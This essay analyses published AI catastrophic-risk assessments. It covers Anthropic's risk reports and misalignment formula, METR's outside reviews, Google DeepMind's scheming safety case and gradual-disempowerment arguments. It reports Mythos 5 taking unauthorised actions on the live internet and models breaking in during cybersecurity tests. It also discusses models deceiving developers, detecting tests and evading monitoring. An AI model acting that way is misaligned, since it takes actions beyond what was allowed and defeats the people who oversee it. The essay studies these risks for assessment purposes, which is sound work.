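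The company chose the four threat models based on both the size and the likelihood of the potential harm. It prioritized sabotage because the potential harm was close to that of its most serious threats, and was at least plausible once models could work at the level of its research scientists. In its August report, the company gives the example of a pandemic, where a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. For expected damages of $200 billion, the event itself would have to cost $20 trillion. By this reasoning, a very unlikely event can deserve more attention than a common one, and a "low" rating is not a reason to drop a threat model.

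### The quantity in the August report

The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July. If Anthropic keeps to its schedule of a report every three to six months, the next is due by mid-February 2027.

The August report defines the risk from misalignment formally. The quantity is the expected total of catastrophic harm that two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, cause through misaligned computations and that nobody prevents. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

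*R* = *R*(covered) + *R*(uncovered) + *R*(engineered).

The *covered* part is harm from misalignment that arises by itself and acts through one of the eight pathways on Anthropic's list. The *uncovered* part is harm from the same kind of misalignment acting through any other pathway. The *engineered* part is harm from misalignment that a person or another AI system deliberately put into the model.

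Anthropic then splits the covered part by the kind of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is a form that the company has reason to think exists. *Pervasive* misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it. *Context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

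*R*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ,

where *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic argues for these levels:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability *p* | Harm *h* | Unmitigated fraction *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
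| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low for *p* × *h* | Low for *p* × *h* | Low |

It also rates the uncovered and engineered parts as low.

With invented numbers, which imply nothing about the real models, the calculation might look like this:

| Part | *p* | *h* (deaths) | *u* | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 40% | 400 |
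| Unknown, context-dependent | 1% | 100,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Uncovered | | | | 300 |
| Engineered | | | | 200 |
| Total | | | | 1,010 |

The known misalignment is certain to occur but contributes only 1% of the total. Pervasive misalignment contributes the most, despite its "very low" probability, and its contribution depends heavily on the factor that Anthropic leaves unrated. If pervasive misalignment killed ten million people instead of one million, the total would rise from 1,010 to 4,610 without contradicting any of the ratings.

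The date of 15 July determines which models the report covers, but the definition gives no period for the harm. The total could include only what those models had done by that date or everything they will do until Anthropic retires them. The definition also sets no date after which later deaths stop counting. The 1,010 deaths in the example could result from one month of use or from three years, so a regulator who wanted a yearly figure could get answers that differ by a factor of 36.

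#### When the factors depend on one another

Many of the ratings depend on the claim that the models probably cannot deceive or act against their developer without anyone noticing. If they can, the lack of warning signs is much weaker evidence against pervasive misalignment, and safeguards would prevent less of the harm. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail too.

Suppose the invented figures above apply if the claim is true, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. In that case pervasive misalignment has a probability of 2% and safeguards miss 90% of its harm, while context-dependent misalignment has a probability of 5% and safeguards miss 50%. The total would be 21,010 deaths. Averaging the two cases gives

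90% × 1,010 + 10% × 21,010 = 3,010 deaths,

about three times the original total, and 70% of it comes from the case that Anthropic considers unlikely.

An assessor has to calculate the total for each case and then average the totals. Using the average probability of pervasive misalignment (0.29%) and the average unmitigated fraction (45%) gives 1,305 deaths from pervasive misalignment. The correct figure is 2,160, because both factors are high in the same case. An assessor who estimates each factor in a separate chapter could easily make this mistake.

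### Is the decomposition more than bookkeeping?

Mowshowitz calls the main equation an accounting identity. He agrees that it is true but doubts that it helps in thinking about the risk. He makes the same complaint about the later steps. Misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or context-dependent, so the categories cover every case whatever the facts are. He writes that splitting each term into three factors would be fine if one could measure them.

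Equations that are true by definition are common in other fields. For example, climate researchers write carbon emissions as population × income per person × energy per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy. This equation is useful because statistical offices measure all four factors, so an analyst can see which one is driving emissions up. Nobody has comparable measurements of the probability or harm of unknown misalignment, so an equation that combines them can make judgements look like calculated results.

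Even so, the decomposition seems useful, since it lets Mowshowitz identify which of Anthropic's claims he rejects. He accepts, given the report's definitions, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. But he rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from it, because any pervasive misalignment that exists today must already have escaped detection. He also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient.

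In the invented example, these two disagreements have very different effects. If safeguards miss 90% of the harm from pervasive misalignment instead of 40%, the total rises from 1,010 to 1,510 deaths. If the uncovered part is ten times as large as assumed, the total rises to 3,710. Someone who wanted to improve this estimate should therefore spend more effort on unlisted pathways, which they could not have learned from a single rating of "low".

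Mowshowitz distrusts the list because Anthropic wrote it and then explained how it deals with each item. Success against these eight dangers would be strong evidence about others only if the eight were like a *held-out test set*, a set of problems that researchers set aside while building a system and use only to test it at the end. But people prepare best for the dangers they have thought of, so this success is little evidence about dangers not on the list. He also became slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he assumed that Anthropic had presented its best arguments and he had expected stronger ones.

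The decomposition is therefore better for organising a disagreement than for calculating a total. It could be more useful if Anthropic gave even a rough range for each factor, because readers could then substitute their own numbers.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic attributes the higher rating for misalignment to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, the company said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain.

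Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the two disclosures that concerned its own models, both made after 15 July. On 30 July the company reported the three break-ins mentioned in the first section. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model was again running without its cybersecurity safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic had not reviewed the records of that test when it published the August report, and it was still analysing both cases at the end of the month.

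Raising the estimate before the analysis was complete makes sense because the estimate is an expected value. New information that makes the reassuring arguments more likely to be wrong raises the expected harm immediately, even though the most likely outcome is still no harm.

The remark about "very low" is harder to reconcile with the rest of the report. The total is at least as large as any of its three parts, and Anthropic rates both the uncovered and the engineered parts as low. If "low" means the same thing throughout, the total could not have been "very low" even if the covered part were zero. Mowshowitz points this out for the engineered part and adds that he would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". Anthropic may have meant that only the covered part was very low, but a reader who sees the phrase in a news story would take it to describe the total.

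Part of the change in rating could also come from a change in scope. February's threat model included inadvertent sabotage and "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes, which would lower the estimate. But August's threat model refers to a higher risk of "significantly harmful" outcomes instead of "catastrophic" ones, which sounds broader and so would raise the estimate. Anthropic does not give an August figure using February's definition.

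Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the review. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes. The review describes the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. It calls the section candid and largely faithful to the evidence, but criticises one passage as more reassuring than the full record supports. It also objects that Anthropic blacked out an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not have time to address them fully before publishing the section. A model's review of an assessment of itself is weak evidence that the assessment is right, as the review acknowledges, but the criticisms are specific enough for someone with the same access to check.

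### A higher estimate for a period already past

In the August report, Anthropic also revises a rating from February and now puts the risk from chemical and biological weapons in that period at "low" instead of "very low". The change presumably concerns known types of weapon, because the rating for new types was already "low".

The reason is that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, but often not thoroughly enough to exclude someone with dangerous intentions. Anthropic admits that its February report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk.

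After discovering the gap, Anthropic searched the old conversations for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from contractors testing the models, and 62 from other sources. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the contractors' conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

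It can seem odd to raise an estimate for a period in which nothing happened, because of a gap that probably did no harm. But the discovery changed what Anthropic believed about its safeguards in general. The company writes that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Suppose the yearly risk of an attack is 0.01% if the safeguards have no serious gap and 0.1% if they have one. If Anthropic thought in February that there was a 5% chance of an undiscovered gap, its estimate would have been

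95% × 0.01% + 5% × 0.1% = 0.0145%.

If finding one gap raises the chance of another to 20%, the estimate nearly doubles to 0.028%, even if the first gap adds nothing to it.

Mowshowitz agrees that the likelihood of similar mistakes is the right thing to worry about, and he stresses how long this one lasted and how many people it affected. In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

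Both cases show that any estimate of residual risk can be wrong because a safeguard is not running where it is assumed to be. The February report accurately described its filters for the traffic they covered, but wrongly assumed that they covered all of it. Testing the filters more carefully would not have corrected that error. An estimate could allow for such errors by including a probability that an important safeguard is not running, and the eleven-month gap is a reason not to make that probability small.

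### Do the ratings stand for numbers?

Anthropic promises on its policy page to "quantify risk" but gives its overall ratings in words. Mowshowitz doesn't think that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and he concludes that the final rating has to be based on an overall impression.

Words can convey a risk estimate if a published scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, also uses words, but it publishes a scale in which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. Without a scale, readers cannot tell whether "very unlikely" allows for a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would be alarming.

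Verbal ratings without a numerical scale can also hide a trend. The rating for sabotage stayed at "very low" from the 2025 pilot to the April update, although Anthropic thought the risk had risen by then. If "very low" means anything below 0.1%, the risk could grow ninefold, from 0.01% to 0.09%, without changing the rating, while a much smaller rise from 0.09% to 0.11% would change it.

Anthropic itself has mixed up "low" and "very low". The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which describes the models' test results, first gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary. Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. Seven weeks later, the August report rated the risk from Mythos 5 and Model 2 as "low". A mistake like the one in the summary would be easier to notice if the ratings were numbers.

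#### New types of weapon

Anthropic does give probabilities for one threat model. In the August report it estimates how likely it is that someone develops a new type of biological or chemical weapon and that this leads to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz reports its ranges for the three steps, and the last two rows below follow from them:

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given group attempts it | 1% | 10% |
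| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone then uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten groups | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts 1 in 50 per decade at the high end and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. This matches the last row, so the company probably had about ten groups in mind.

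If an event like COVID-19 costs $20 trillion and a new weapon would do ten times as much damage, which is the least Anthropic expects, the expected damage is between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. These amounts cover the whole risk. The part that AI adds, which a developer's decisions affect most directly, could be much smaller.

Mowshowitz considers the estimates too low. He notes that, by Anthropic's account, the first step is probably already happening, and he thinks 5% to 20% per decade is far too optimistic for the last step, given the history of accidents. He also suggests that the chance of success may depend on how much AI helps. He objects to treating the top of the range as a ceiling when the model behind it is so uncertain. The top of the range, 1 in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% a year. If there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 2% a year, the overall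 estimate is 0.38% a year, almost twice as high.

These criticisms are possible only because Anthropic published the ranges. For automated research, by contrast, the company says "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" and mostly reports measurements of what its models can do. On a set of technical problems that its staff had already solved, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. This gap is evidence about how close that point is, but it can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February and "low" in August. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found the evidence for the February rating inadequate.

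#### Thresholds that move

Anthropic also uses capability thresholds, which have changed between reports. In May 2026 the company revised the threshold for new types of weapon from a model that could "significantly help" the groups in question to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give such groups significant help, which means they might well have met the old one.

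According to the policy page, the revision is meant to track the threat more closely. That may be right, since help with routine tasks need not make a new weapon possible. Mowshowitz accepts the new wording as a description of the main danger but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could contribute. He expects any leading company to adjust a threshold that a model crosses in an apparently harmless way, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. He would prefer companies to respect their thresholds even when it seems not to matter, because people under pressure to release a product will find reasons why their case is an exception.

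A risk rating could help here because it doesn't depend on a single threshold. If the risk is the same before and after a revision, the rating should be too. But this works only if the rating has its own fixed definition.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly publish judgements about what their models can do. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI classified a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical". Google DeepMind assesses whether its models have reached the critical capability levels in its safety framework. Both companies then consider safeguards when deciding whether and how to release a model, whereas Anthropic rates the risk that remains after safeguards.

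| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main published result | Level of risk for each threat model, in words | Capability tier in each area | Whether a model has reached a critical capability level |
| Safeguards | Included in the rating | Assessed separately | Assessed separately |
| Usual subject | All the company's models, with a focus on the most capable | One model or family of models | One model or family of models |

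A model in a higher tier does not necessarily pose a higher risk. For example, if ten would-be attackers have access to a top-tier model, each has a 20% chance of success with its help, and safeguards fail to stop 5% of them, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 20% × 5% = 0.1. If a model one tier lower has 1,000 would-be attackers among its users, each has a 2% chance of success, and safeguards miss 10% of them, the expected number is 1,000 × 2% × 10% = 2, which is 20 times as high. OpenAI limited access to its most capable model's hacking abilities for similar reasons, but the model's tier does not reflect that restriction.

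Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also considers the harm that remains after safeguards, but it does not appear to publish its estimates of that harm. Outsiders can therefore see the tier and the decision, but not the judgement about remaining harm that led from one to the other.

One advantage of capability tiers is that a company can test what a model does without guessing how many terrorists will try to use it, and another laboratory can repeat the test. A tier can also trigger specific precautions before anyone has agreed on a probability. Anthropic's ratings come closer to telling the public how much harm to expect, which is what it wants to know, but they depend on judgements that no test can settle, about attackers, unknown faults and the company's own mistakes. Publishing both would let readers see whether a rating changed because the model became more capable, the safeguards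 became weaker or the company changed its mind.

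## Outside reviews of developers' risk assessments

Developers rate the risk from their own products, so a rating is more credible if someone outside the company has checked it. METR has checked Anthropic's ratings several times. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models and credits for running them.

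### The misalignment rating

METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report came out on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not compare its claims with the company's records. By then Anthropic had announced wider access for independent evaluators, but METR had taken on the review before the announcement and did not get that access.

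Anthropic could veto METR's review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but says its conclusions did not change. Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because the public would not see a review that a company had blocked.

Mowshowitz sums up the result in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low." That agreement covers only the risks Anthropic rated, which exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Because "low" has no numerical definition, METR and Anthropic could both use the word while one has ten times as much harm in mind as the other.

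A reviewer who has only the document can still check whether its arguments support its conclusions. For example, Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but none of its four arguments supports that conclusion alone. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each support a judgment of "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its analysis of how it trained these particular models each support only "somewhat unlikely".

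Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the analysis of the training leaves a 20% chance of misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of the other three arguments makes the odds four times lower. The odds are then 1 to 256, a probability of 0.4%. But if the three arguments all depend on the same assumption, they may lower the odds only as much as one of them would, which would leave a probability of 5.9%. The shared assumption could be that the models do not detect when people are testing them. Anthropic lists among the section's limitations the possibility that models detect tests more often than it believes, and nobody can rule this out by reading the report.

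### Two reviews of automated research

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR accepted the "very low" rating only because of evidence from after the model's release, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

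The sample size probably matters more than the miscounted answer. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace them, and 19 say no and one doesn't answer. Counting the blank as a "no" gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the share of all the company's researchers who would say yes. Leaving it out gives a bound of 15%. If the missing answer was really a "yes", the bound is 22%. With 200 answers, all "no", it would be 1.5%.

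METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for AI substantially speeding up research before it can do all of it. Surveying more people about full replacement would not fix this omission. A model that doubles the speed of weapons research could be dangerous even if it replaces no researchers.

METR published two versions of this review. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the second takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, also finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommends that people read the original. In March, METR (2026) had also published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Keeping both versions is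 useful because it shows how well the company did without help. With only the corrected text, readers could not distinguish a developer whose reviewers had caught a serious error from one that had not made it.

METR had far more information for its 5 November review of the same subject in the August report. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data as part of METR's larger, 11-week study of AI development at the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw in that study, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled drew on test scores that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

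METR found that the catastrophic risk was low and that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold concerns AI's effect on the pace of research, and a catastrophe would require further steps, such as someone using the results to build a weapon. But the second finding suggests that the low rating may not last long.

The terms had also changed. Anthropic could now remove only non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had removed any and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. In the larger study, Anthropic used this right to cut most of the key evidence from METR's text of about 100 pages.

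Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up, which would increase the danger. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one against giving them to a second reviewer under the same confidentiality terms, who could tell the public whether METR had interpreted them correctly.

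### What METR's agreement is worth

METR's first review of this kind was of the 2025 pilot report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant its sabotage risk rating to cover future models within a specified scope as well as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw drafts with and without redactions. Bowman and colleagues report that METR and an internal review team both agreed with the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic substantially revised its threat models as a result of the process. It also changed its training so that a model's written reasoning would more faithfully reflect how the model reaches its answers.

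| Section or report under review | What METR saw | Level of risk | Reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, 2025 pilot | Full drafts and other materials | Agreed: very low | Some arguments and evidence |
| Automated research, February 2026 | The report and some non-public material | Agreed: very low | Evidence inadequate |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | The internal report only | Agreed: low | Methodology |
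| Automated research, August 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed: low | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating all four times. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely METR would have been to agree if the rating had been wrong. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a risk is low. A reviewer who reads only the company's report might agree 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 60% of the time when it isn't. The reviewer's agreement then raises the 90% to

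(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 93%.

If a reviewer with access to internal records would wrongly agree only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 98%. The four agreements also can't be treated as independent, because one organisation reviewed one company all four times and could have repeated a mistake.

Reviewers have probably faced little pressure so far, because agreeing with a rating of "low" doesn't delay a product. They will face more when they think the risk is high and the company that chose them wants to release the model.

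### Google DeepMind's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in.
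2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

Six outside reviewers, from a group that included SaferAI, each spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and worked from its public documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes the results.

The reviewers first objected that the safety case did not define "severe harm". In other work, Google DeepMind had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and said that society, not the company, should decide which harms qualify. The reviewers said that until society agrees on a definition, the company has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. They set their own threshold at a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.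 This is much closer to the American state laws than to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The threshold for severe harm affects whether the first step of the argument is true. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without any stealth and highlighted two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' definition, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. If the threshold were hundreds of billions of dollars, neither case would be a counterexample to the first step of Google DeepMind's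 argument.

A defender of the safety case could also reply that both incidents were accidents. They show that a single change can do enormous damage once people have accepted it, but not that an AI model could get people to accept a change it knew to be harmful. Still, a harmful change might look like an honest mistake, so the examples weaken the claim that only a model highly skilled at deception could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind also offered little evidence for that claim. The reviewers found only an analogy with how well companies have supervised human employees, without worked examples or formal threat modelling.

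Doubt about the first step limits how much the tests in the second step can prove. Suppose the tests make it 99% certain that the model lacks the necessary stealth, but there is a 20% chance that severe harm doesn't require stealth. If the two are independent, the argument from stealth has an 80% × 99%, or about 79%, chance of establishing safety. Better stealth tests could raise this to 80% at most.

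#### What else was undefined

The reviewers could not tell what system the safety case covered, because "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and protective filters. A model that can only answer questions has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can run programs.

The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and runs products such as Search and Android. If each user adds a one-in-a-million chance of a severe incident per year, the yearly risk is 0.01% with 100 users and about 17% with 185,000. Partly for this reason, the reviewers judged that the safety case might need to meet the strict standards that other industries apply to their most dangerous systems.

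The safety case also didn't specify how long it would apply. Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals, and if one stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next test will too. The reviewers point out that the company is actively trying to improve some of the abilities that would make scheming possible, because they also make a product more useful. They wanted the safety case to specify what observation would invalidate it.

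It was also unclear whether the safety case covered harm from mistakes or from a person misusing a scheming model. The reviewers concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment, so proving that a model cannot scheme would not address that risk.

The reviewers concluded that their concerns materially affected the scope of the safety case and its use in decisions. They did not know whether Google DeepMind had relied on the safety case when releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. If it was only research, the missing engineering documents are a less serious fault. Some gaps may exist only in the published version. The reviewers praised the company for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do and for publishing its tests, which made their criticism possible.

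### Greenblatt's 2%

In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low" and wrote of an "achievable path", which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took to mean a path to keeping risks low in future. Greenblatt replied that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has such a path if AI progresses as fast as he and the company expect.

More precisely, he claimed that if Anthropic succeeds in its aim of being a leading company that builds powerful AI within five years, no available plan has more than a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk Anthropic imposes below 2%. He meant the risk as a reasonable evaluator would assess it in advance. He added that the company could reduce the risk significantly and would probably not cause an existential catastrophe.

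Greenblatt's 2% is therefore a threshold, not his own estimate of the risk. If there is at least a 90% chance that a reasonable evaluator would put the risk at 2% or more, and the evaluator's figures are right on average, the overall risk is at least 90% × 2% = 1.8%. Greenblatt thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, so his own estimate must be below 50%. Someone could agree with him whether they put the risk at 3% or 30%.

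His target quantity differs from Anthropic's rating in almost every respect:

| | Anthropic's April rating | Greenblatt's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Current models, mainly Mythos Preview | All of Anthropic's models, including future ones |
| Severity threshold | Catastrophe, in its plain meaning | Existential catastrophe |
| Exposure period | Use of the current models | Until Anthropic has built powerful AI, within about five years |
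| Result | "Very low" | Probably 2% or more |

Anthropic and Greenblatt could both be right. If current models carry a risk of 0.01% and the models of the next five years carry 5%, Anthropic's rating is fair and the risk is still well above Greenblatt's 2% limit. A series of low ratings would not refute him either, because small risks from successive models add up. His 2% also excludes disasters from which humanity could recover.

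Greenblatt seems to use the risk that Anthropic "imposes" to mean the whole risk from its systems rather than its marginal risk, though this is unclear.

Anthropic replied that it had meant only the specific alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview, not all future ones. It revised the text to claim an achievable path to "significant improvement" on at least those failures. This corrected the sentence but did not answer Greenblatt's main question, which was whether the company expects to keep the total risk low. He believes many Anthropic employees share his doubts, and he would have preferred the company to say so or not to comment on future risk.

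Greenblatt's claim is a personal judgement, like the answers in an expert survey, and he doesn't show in his argument how he arrived at 2%. The claim may also be out of date. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

### What a reviewer can check

Outside reviewers can most easily check an assessment's definitions and reasoning. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case needed only public documents and about four months of one person's work to find that it did not define its central term. Reviewers can also look for missing routes to harm, as METR did with partly automated research, but they cannot show that no others exist.

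Evidence is harder to check, because a document can be consistent and still get the facts wrong. Someone who read only Anthropic's February report could not have discovered that the company's bioweapon filters were not running on the contractor platforms. That would have required access to the systems or to records of what passed through them.

Even with full access, a reviewer cannot confirm a very small risk from experience. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a risk of 1% or more per reporting period would take about 300 periods without a catastrophe, or 75 to 150 years at Anthropic's reporting pace. More elaborate methods do not make up for the lack of data. Two of the reviewers of the safety case used a formal theory to weigh its evidence and found that the exercise helped them think, but its results were not directly useful.

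Some of the claims behind a rating can be tested much sooner than the rating itself. A developer could predict what share of planted misbehaviour its monitoring will catch in the next six months, or how a new model will score on a research test, and the next reviewer could compare the predictions with the results. A developer that repeatedly overestimated its own monitoring would give outsiders a reason to distrust its "low" rating, though good predictions would not prove that the chance of a catastrophe is very small.

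## Harms that a single number leaves out

Every estimate leaves out some harms. The number is too low if the estimate was meant to include them, which was the kind of objection METR raised about partly automated research. A number may be correct when the omitted harms are outside what it was meant to measure, but the omission still matters because readers often take the answer to a narrow question as the answer to a broad one.

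### Many small losses

An international scientific review lists scams, fraud, blackmail and extortion among the growing criminal uses of AI, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* (2026). These crimes seldom add up to one large event. If AI was responsible for a tenth of the nearly $21 billion in online crime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, it caused $2.1 billion of damage, about twice the $1 billion threshold in the American state laws. But that damage would come from many separate frauds, presumably none of them near $1 billion.

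Deaths can accumulate in the same way, as with copies of system C. In February, Anthropic excluded suicide, self-harm and the encouragement of users' delusions from its risk report and left them to other research. A chatbot with 200 million users that contributed to the death of one user in a million each year would contribute to 200 deaths annually.

Leaving out losses that aren't part of a large event makes an estimate of expected total harm too low, but it doesn't affect an estimate of the chance of a large event. A developer could cover both by publishing a yearly total of losses next to the probability.

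Some small harms are hard to count. An engineer who relies on a wrong figure from a chatbot, for example, may never find out where the error came from. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) gives misleading AI output as an example of a risk outside Anthropic's August report. When a reader asked in the comments whether careful searching would mostly solve that problem, the reply was that people at work want to finish quickly, and handing a task to an AI is much faster.

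### Slow harm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability. These weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

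Assessing each disruption separately can badly understate accumulative risk. Suppose that a severe shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that one such shock in a hundred would cause a collapse. AI then weakens public trust, the reliability of news and the backup systems for electricity, and each of these changes triples the chance that a shock ends in collapse.

| What AI has weakened | Chance that a shock causes collapse | Yearly risk of collapse |
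|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.02% |
| Any one of the three | 3% | 0.06% |
| All three | 27% | 0.54% |

Three assessors who each studied one change would each report an increase of 0.04 percentage points, for a total of 0.12. The true increase is 0.52 points, more than four times as much, assuming the effects multiply. It could be smaller than 0.12 if all three changes damaged the same capacity to recover.

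Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly and permanently lose their influence over society without a sudden shock or any AI system rebelling, and that each step might look sensible to whoever took it. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice also give people some direct control. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions lose much of their reason to serve human interests, and the direct controls weaken too. Changes in one area then drive changes in others, for example when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence laws.

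One objection is that people would use AI to defend themselves. If AI systems reliably follow instructions, a voter can ask one which policies threaten her influence and how to oppose them. But seeing the problem may not be enough to solve it. A company that keeps human managers could lose its customers to one that replaces them with AI, so companies might keep replacing managers even if all of them wanted to stop.

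Critics can also point out that people can have influence without working, as pensioners do by voting and owning property. But governments enforce those rights, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour has less reason to do so. Some oil-rich states raise little tax and give their people little say. Norway is an exception, and it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive if they are strong beforehand.

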